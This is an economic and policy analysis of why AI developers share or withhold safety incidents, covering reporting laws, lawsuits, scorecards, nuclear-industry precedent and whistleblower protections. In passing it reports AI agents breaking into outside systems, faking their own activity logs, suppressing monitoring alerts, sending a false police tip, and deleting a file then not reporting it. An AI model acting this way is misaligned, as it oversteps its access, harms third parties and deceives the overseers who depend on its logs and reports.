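A duty to report changes the other side of the decision. In the example, a developer does better by 3 when it withholds. If the law punishes withholding with a penalty F, and the chance of detection is q, withholding stops paying when

q × F > 3

At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty therefore has to exceed 30. A safe harbour that removes e reduces the gain from withholding to 1, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

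| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed, without a safe harbour | Penalty must exceed, with a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 10 |
| 25% | 12 | 4 |
| 50% | 6 | 2 |

These penalties would make a developer share with its rivals, but existing laws mostly require it to report to an authority. If the authority keeps the report secret, the developer neither loses ground to competitors nor benefits from a safer industry. It risks only a loss of 2 from exposure, so with a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 20 to make it report. But its rivals learn nothing unless the authority warns them.

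A duty to report also binds all developers at once. With two developers, each gets a payoff of 3 if both share and 0 if neither does, so each may prefer a law that compels both to share over having no law. That could explain why OpenAI, which opposed an earlier California bill on AI safety, wanted a stricter law by August 2026. OpenAI made the request after it had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that has admitted its own failures has little to lose from a rule that makes competitors do the same. OpenAI also obviously wanted to look responsible.

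A developer cannot report something it has not noticed, whatever the penalty. If the deadline for reporting starts when the developer discovers an incident, a developer that avoids looking never has to report. A duty to report therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

### Reporting laws in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in 2026. It covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, with stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million (METR, *Frontier AI regulations*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

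The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others have signed, sets out how developers can comply.

| Rules | Events that a developer must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | $1 million per violation |
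| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

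California's penalty is small for the companies it covers, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer in the stricter tier. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty for one violation is no more than $100,000, and a developer could easily gain more by staying silent about an embarrassing failure. In the EU, a developer with worldwide sales of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million, or an expected $30 million at the same chance of detection.

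The chance of catching violations may be low in California. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, and leaves the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

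Most of the information collected under SB 53 stays out of public view. Developers file their reports with the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report that combines the incidents and removes names, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the office to omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. EU authorities must also protect trade secrets in the information they receive.

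This secrecy reduces the competitive disadvantage of reporting and the harm from exposure, but it makes the reports much less useful to other developers. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. An anonymous annual summary could arrive many months after an incident and still lack the detail a rival needs to know what to search for. California could publish a short technical warning without naming the developer, as NASA does for aviation hazards. But there are so few leading developers that readers might guess whose model had failed.

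### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law's test for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attack killed or injured nobody, and nothing suggests losses on that scale.

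SB 53's rule on deception came closest to applying. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, noted that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. But the law covers deception only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to produce deception. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking, not whether they would deceive it, so a stricter official might have decided that the exception for evaluations did not apply, but would still have had to find that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

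GovAI reports that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The difference is probably due to the EU's separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which does not depend on death or injury. Yet EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Other developers had to learn from OpenAI's public announcement.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law for certifying independent organisations that review AI models (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). Two months later, the governor's office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor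 of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would create federal oversight of advanced AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement (*Congress moves at tech pace*).

### When disclosures become evidence

A developer below the threshold for reporting can still be sued. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not for failing to report. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he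 challenges.

In its suit, California uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October announcement that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers need safety findings like this one. If publishing such research helps a state sue, lawyers at other companies have a reason to delay or soften theirs.

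The complaint also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. According to the attorney general, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for a difficulty every major developer had found.

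Other developers might respond to this by publishing less, since their own words could become evidence. Or they might draw the opposite lesson, that a partial account is the most dangerous choice because it reveals a problem and invites an accusation of hiding the rest. The case may also have little to do with disclosure, as Hugging Face had detected the attack and would probably have traced it to OpenAI anyway. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

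Fear of such lawsuits could matter a great deal in the two-developer game. If it raised e from 2 to 4, a developer that shared alone would receive −5, and the smallest δ that sustains repeated exchange would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. If it raised e above 5, the developers would lose even if both shared.

Four days before California sued, four campaign groups brought a wider case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the Hugging Face attack and four other events, all involving agents from OpenAI or Anthropic. One is the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily. The complaint also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

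Candid developers thus supplied much of the evidence. But the groups also sued SpaceX, whose models were not involved in any of those five events. If a developer can expect a lawsuit whether or not it discloses, disclosing adds less to its losses than it seems to.

### Near misses as a duty or a choice

GovAI's policy brief of September 2026 proposes seven changes to reporting laws. Two would extend the reporting duty to near misses and failures during training, testing and internal use. With those two changes, California law would have required reports on the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

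Two more requirements would make failures easier to trace. Developers would have to ensure that an agent's actions can be attributed to its developer, and they would have to preserve specified data. Hugging Face did not know at first who had attacked it, and OpenAI's staff had accidentally erased the agents' message board during a clean-up. If better attribution and records raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed in the example would fall from 30 to 6.

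GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, and a trial of safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan repairs, somebody would check that they made them, and the lessons would have to reach the rest of the industry. If the lessons weren't shared, a report could satisfy the law and still leave other developers exposed to the same failure.

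The Frontier Model Forum warns that an overly broad duty to report can discourage developers from voluntarily sharing early signs of trouble. If the risk of starting a formal process added 1 to the exposure cost of a warning, the smallest δ that sustains repeated exchange would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. The Forum also objects to short deadlines that assume a developer has already found the root cause, because such deadlines produce unreliable reports.

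The concern about the volume of reports has some support. OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of possible security incidents in September 2026. NASA handles around 100,000 reports a year, but these are voluntary, and its analysts can choose which to examine further. A law that required a full investigation of every anomaly would overwhelm developers and officials.

A narrower definition would avoid much of this problem. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, it found only four break-ins of comparable severity. A law could require developers to send a short notice whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system, even if it does no damage, and leave vaguer warning signs to voluntary reporting. Developers could send the notice within days and the explanation later. The law could also include a promise that authorities will not treat a warning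 to another developer as an admission.

GovAI's argument is stronger for near misses of this kind. The Forum's voluntary agreement produced no known warning before OpenAI's public announcement. Members may still warn one another privately, so a new duty should not put that at risk. Dixon and Frase's mixed system fits this evidence better than either approach alone. They note that American cybersecurity policy has moved in a similar direction by adding mandatory reporting in selected areas where the government had relied on voluntary standards.

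### Reports across borders

Under a national reporting law, only one government may learn of a failure that threatens users everywhere. On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international trial of AI incident reporting to a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. Countries that chose to join would first agree on incident categories and what information to share. They would then test ways to collect and exchange it securely before considering anything larger, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

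Wong took aviation as his model and wanted to include near misses that existing laws do not cover. He also noted that governments and businesses encounter serious failures when they use AI. A bank or ministry that reports a dangerous failure in somebody else's model gives up no advantage over rival developers and usually risks less embarrassment than the developer would. Such reports could reveal problems that a developer has missed or concealed, though users cannot see a developer's internal tests.

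The proposal concerns exchange between countries. To help developers, each government would still need a way to pass the lessons back to companies, including those based elsewhere. Governments could face some of the same competitive pressures as the developers they oversee, and might hesitate to share details that could help a foreign competitor or reveal a weakness in their own systems.

### Evaluators inside the companies

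Outsiders who work inside a developer can learn about failures without waiting for it to report them. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions.

In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

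These evaluators could raise the chance of detection more than any rule that relies on outsiders' suspicions. They might also have noticed sooner that one team at OpenAI knew about the message board while its leaders did not. But bank examiners have legal powers, whereas evaluators depend on a contract with the company they examine. An evaluator that hopes to keep its access may hesitate to publish damaging findings, and the agreed scope of its work can exclude the records that would show who knew about a failure.

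METR now has people inside both companies, so it is well placed to notice when they have the same fault. Its confidentiality terms determine whether it can warn one company about a failure it has seen at the other.

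## Reputation and personal satisfaction

Customers, investors and job applicants can also reward a developer for being candid by trusting it more, or punish it for silence. Hall classifies a good reputation as one of two soft rewards. The other is personal satisfaction, which only individuals can feel, so it matters when employees influence what their company discloses.

### When silence counts as bad news

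In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a firm might reveal unflattering facts about itself even if nobody pays it to. They assumed that the audience knows the firm has the information, and that the firm can stay silent but cannot get away with lying.

Suppose every developer runs the same safety test and gets a score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. Customers know that each developer has a score but see only the published ones. If nobody publishes, customers assume each developer scored 50, the average, so developers that scored more than 50 gain by publishing. Customers then infer that the silent developers scored between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so those above 25 publish too. Customers now assume the remaining silent developers scored 12.5 on average. This continues until every developer that scored above 0 has a reason to publish.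 Economists call this *unravelling*.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure harms the developer. If publishing does a developer as much damage as losing 10 points, developers that scored below 20 stay silent. A developer that scored exactly 20 ends up with the equivalent of 10 if it publishes, and customers assume it scored 10 if it doesn't. Competitive harm and harm from exposure both have this effect.

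For reputation to reward disclosure, customers also have to be suspicious enough of developers that stay silent. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this kind of suspicion in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. One player could reveal a number or withhold it, and another had to guess it. The guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld, so players with low numbers gained by withholding them.

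AI customers may also be overlooking what developers don't publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish their results on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as programming. Far fewer publish results on benchmarks for responsible AI. Any of these companies could run such a test, so customers have reason to ask why the results are missing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that leading developers are disclosing less than before. We would expect them to disclose more if silence did much damage to their reputations.

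### When nobody knows whether there is anything to tell

Accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some firms will withhold information even when disclosing it is free and helps no competitor. A firm with no news usually cannot prove that it has none, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

In the example, suppose that each developer has run the test with probability p, and that customers cannot tell which ones have. Let t be the score that customers assume for a silent developer, as a fraction of 100. A developer with a score publishes it only if it is above t, so

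t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

The denominator is the share of developers that stay silent, made up of those that never ran the test (1 − p) and those hiding a score below t (pt). The numerator is the sum of their scores, which average 1/2 for the first group and t/2 for the second. The solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that a developer has a score | Developers hide scores below | Share of silent developers that are hiding a score |
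|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

Even when customers are 90% sure that a developer has a score, almost a quarter of the developers that have one keep it secret.

Dye's assumption usually holds for AI incidents, because outsiders cannot see what happens in a developer's private tests. GovAI notes that although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public learned of the recent incidents only from developers, companies breached by the developers' agents, government evaluators and independent researchers. The public had received no official notice that a developer had an incident to explain.

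Developers have even more reason to stay silent about incidents than about test scores. Customers assume that an untested developer is average, but they may assume that a developer with no reported break-ins has had none. If they do, reporting any break-in makes a developer look worse than staying silent would.

A company can hide its incidents by staying silent, but not once it has to answer a direct question. The break-ins through the contractor Irregular show how this can happen. After Anthropic published its cases, people had a reason to ask whether Irregular's other clients had the same problem. Meta and Google then confirmed their own cases once journalists had learned of them.

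Reports from users could also make a developer's silence more suspicious. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents, including 237 that involve unauthorised access. An AI model sorted the complaints and rated 121 severe, but nobody has verified the events. A popular product will also attract more complaints than an equally faulty one that few people use. Customers can still learn from the collection that a kind of failure is common, which would make it harder to believe that a developer has never seen it.

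Admitting a failure first can help a company if the failure would have come out anyway. In experiments published in 2005, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people considered an organisation more credible when it announced its own crisis than when somebody else revealed it. Because the crisis became public in both cases, the experiments don't show that disclosure is better for a company's reputation than successfully keeping the failure secret, which is the choice Google faced until the newspaper contacted it.

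### The developer that looks hardest

People who judge developers by the number of incidents they report may prefer the more dangerous developer. Suppose developer A's agents commit 10 break-ins in a year. A searches its records carefully, finds 8 and publishes all of them. Developer B's agents commit 20, but B barely looks, finds 2 and publishes both. B seems four times as safe as A, although its agents break in twice as often.

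Both developers published everything they found, so a rule against concealment would not correct the mistake. It would even give A a reason to search less. Anthropic's wider search after its fourth break-in found no others of similar severity. If it had found more, a simple count would have made the company look worse for having checked.

To compare the two developers fairly, an outsider would have to divide the number of incidents each one reports by the share it detects. A detects 80%, so its 8 reports imply 8/0.8 = 10 incidents, and B detects 10%, so its 2 reports imply 2/0.1 = 20. An auditor could estimate these shares by planting records of fake break-ins among a developer's real records and counting how many the developer finds. Without such a test, a developer can at least publish how many records it searched and how.

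Industry-wide incident totals are also ambiguous. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The 55% increase could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that more people reported its failures.

### What safety scorecards reward

A public scorecard could give a developer credit for reporting bad news. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. In the latest edition (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

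Incident reporting is one of ten indicators under information sharing. The others include signing voluntary codes, publishing the standing instructions a developer gives its models, and answering the institute's survey. Each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators, so a developer cannot predict how much a candid report would improve its grade.

For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered four kinds of evidence on incident reporting. It found no formal system for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, but it did find promises from Anthropic and Google DeepMind to notify governments about dangerous models.

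The third kind of evidence was public reports, most of which described misuse by outsiders. OpenAI had published eight, on subjects such as covert influence campaigns. Reports like these show the developer catching someone else's wrongdoing, so they are far less embarrassing for it than an account of its own agents breaking into a company.

For the last kind, sharing within the industry, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all received the same entry for having joined the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, with a note that it was unclear how members used it. A member that had shared nothing would therefore look the same as one that had shared a lot.

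The July 2026 edition adds an indicator, in a different area, for how companies handle harms their AI has caused or allegedly caused. A developer that reveals an incident might therefore gain under one indicator and lose under the other. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the summer's disclosures, so the July grades cannot show which effect is larger.

Scorecards are better at discouraging silence about a company's general practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributed the gap between the best and worst companies partly to limited disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey for the July edition. Their overall scores averaged 0.58 out of 4.3, against 1.83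 for the five companies that answered. Silence may not have caused the whole difference, since careful companies may be more willing to answer surveys. But reviewers can treat a missing answer as bad news, much as Grossman and Milgrom predicted, because they know that every company either has a written safety policy or lacks one.

### Good results without disclosure

The security company Gray Swan launched a different kind of scorecard, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan writes its own safety tests, runs models on them and publishes every result. It keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

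Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a cheating test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

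These figures measure how a model behaves and do not depend on what its developer discloses. OpenAI came first on this benchmark about two weeks after California accused it in court of revealing too little about its failures. A developer can build a well-behaved model and still be secretive about accidents that happened while building it.

A customer who chooses GPT-6.2 Astra for its low cheating rate gives OpenAI a reason to train honest agents. OpenAI gets that reward whether it publishes its incidents or hides them, so it has no effect on the decision to share. In the invented example, a developer needs a reward of more than 3 to share, and only what it gains because it shared counts towards that amount.

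Results like Gray Swan's could still encourage disclosure indirectly. If a model cheats in most runs of an outside test, few people will believe that its developer has never seen it cheat, so the developer's silence will look more like concealment. A developer whose models do well on outside tests also risks less by admitting an incident, because customers have other evidence that its models are usually safe.

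A scorecard meant to reward disclosure would need to grade it separately from safety. Reviewers could ask how soon after discovery the developer warned others, whether the warning gave rivals enough detail to search their own systems, and how much of its own records the developer had searched. A company that reported five break-ins well would get a high grade for disclosure and a low one for safety. Customers would probably care more about the safety grade. The disclosure grade would matter more to governments, insurers and other developers, which need to know whether they can rely on what a company tells them.

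### Nuclear operators under pressure from their peers

American nuclear power companies provide the best evidence that an industry's opinion of its members can change how they behave. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading readings led operators to cut back the emergency cooling, but they discovered the problem in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, a valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor's core melted.

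The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO collects reports of unusual events at each plant, analyses them and sends the lessons to the other plants. It also inspects the plants, using teams that include experienced staff borrowed from other companies.

INPO rates each plant and keeps the ratings from the public. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO's president showed the ratings to the plants' chief executives at a private annual meeting. Executives whose plants had bad ratings had to sit among people whose respect they wanted and whose business they had put at risk. They could not claim that a bad plant had no problems to report, because INPO had inspected it.

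Nuclear plant executives faced more than embarrassment in front of their peers. In 1987 the government regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, then sent the owner's board a severe criticism of its senior managers, and the chief executive soon left. The industry's insurer also took INPO's ratings into account. Because both a regulator and an insurer reinforced INPO's pressure, we cannot tell from its record what peer pressure alone would achieve.

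INPO's members also had much less to lose by helping one another than AI developers do. Most were local monopolies whose customers could not switch to another member, so the competitive cost, c, was close to zero. The benefit to each member from the others' safety, s, was large because an accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. If c were 0 and s were 6 in the invented example, with e still 2, a developer that shared alone would gain 4 and would need no reward.

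INPO survived after some states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s. But competing nuclear plants sell the same electricity, and buyers seldom care which plant it came from. A company choosing between Claude and Gemini may care a great deal about which has the better safety record.

AI developers could still copy INPO's private ratings. An inspector that worked inside every leading developer could rank them on how well they look for failures and warn one another, then share the ranking privately with their chief executives. Customers would not see it, so a bad rating would lose a developer less business than a public one would. But the executives would be direct rivals, and any of them could profit by leaking another company's rating.

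### What employees want

A chief executive may be embarrassed if other chief executives learn of a failure, but most of the people who know about it are employees, who have their own motives. Many AI researchers trained as scientists, and scientists generally regard sharing results as part of the job. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described this as one of the norms of science.

Scientists often break the norm of openness. In *To Share or Not to Share?* (2010), Martine Haas and Sangchan Park used survey answers from academic life scientists to link withholding to reference groups, the people whose conduct a scientist takes as a guide to what is acceptable. A survey cannot prove that colleagues cause withholding, because secretive people may choose to work together. If colleagues do have this influence, a researcher who moves from a university to a secretive company may gradually stop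 seeing secrecy as a breach of the norm.

In an earlier survey on withholding, published in 2002, Eric Campbell and colleagues sent questionnaires to 2,893 life scientists at 100 American universities, and 64% responded. Of the geneticists who had asked other academics for data or materials behind published work, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Only 12% of geneticists admitted refusing anyone. One reason for the gap could be that one scientist can refuse many requests, but some respondents may also have forgotten or hidden their own refusals.

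Of the geneticists who had withheld something, 80% cited the effort that sharing required, 64% wanted to protect a junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% wanted to protect their own. Credit for publishing therefore encourages scientists to announce a result, but also to keep back whatever might help someone else announce the next one first.

Carolin Haeussler (2011) analysed how 1,694 bio-scientists in universities and companies decided whether to answer a colleague's request for information. In both settings, they were less likely to share information when it had more competitive value.

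Researchers place a high value on being able to publish. The economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that each of a group of biologists had received from different employers, and found that employers that let them publish offered roughly a quarter less pay. An AI developer that restricts publication may therefore have to pay more to hire the same people, so even a company that doesn't value openness has a reason to allow some.

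Credit encourages people to share safety findings more than it encourages them to report incidents. A researcher who discovers a cause of deceptive behavior in models can list the paper on a CV, but an engineer who left a test connected to the internet gains nothing by describing the mistake in detail. Developers could make incident reports more rewarding by naming the people who find and investigate failures, as scientific papers name their authors. This may be less risky than paying them a bonus, which could weaken their sense of duty.

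### Conscience and resignation

Some employees want their companies to do things that would lose money. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A slower pace could delay products the signatories' employers planned to sell.

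The letter is weaker evidence about sharing safety findings. It concerned the speed of development, and employees can want development to slow down without wanting to tell a rival about their own team's mistakes. The heads of several leading developers also publicly backed a slowdown in September, so the employees' views were not entirely different from their employers'.

People who resign give up more than people who sign a letter. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other in February. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's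 culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Robinson's departure is the most relevant because his job was to tell the public about the safety of OpenAI's models, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI had stopped him from disclosing anything. Coxon left Anthropic even though it had published more about its own failures that summer than most of its rivals had, so candour about incidents may not satisfy an employee who objects to the whole enterprise.

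On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers. Those who leave can criticise their former employers more freely, but they lose access to the test records, and the company loses some of the people most likely to argue for a warning. Whether resignations lead to more disclosure depends partly on what former employees may legally reveal.

### Contracts that silence and laws that protect

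Employment contracts usually forbid staff to reveal confidential information, which often includes details of safety failures. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from the promise.

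The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop enforcing such promises, set up anonymous ways to raise concerns, and not punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

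California's SB 53 fills part of that gap. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from punishment when they report certain dangers to the authorities or to managers who can act on them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the danger must be specific, substantial and connected to a catastrophic risk, unless the employee is reporting a breach of SB 53 itself. An engineer who reported a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not be protected, because that incident fell far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The law also does not protect an engineer who shares such information with a friend at a rival developer.

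A company's written policy can differ from the way it treats people who speak up. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute's index therefore grades a company's reporting culture and record separately from the quality of its policy. Sixteen of the 34 questions in the index's survey concern whistleblowing, which gives companies a reason to publish their whistleblowing policies.

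Protected employees can make silence riskier for a company even if none of them ever speaks. If 20 people know about an incident and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In the invented example, a penalty for withholding would have to exceed only about 4.7 at that chance of detection, compared with 30 at a 10% chance.

A company that fears whistleblowers may tell fewer employees about an incident. If only three know, the chance of a report falls to about 14%. Fewer people can then recognise the same fault elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's leaders did not know in early July what one of its teams had seen in May, and deliberately restricting such knowledge would make such ignorance more common.
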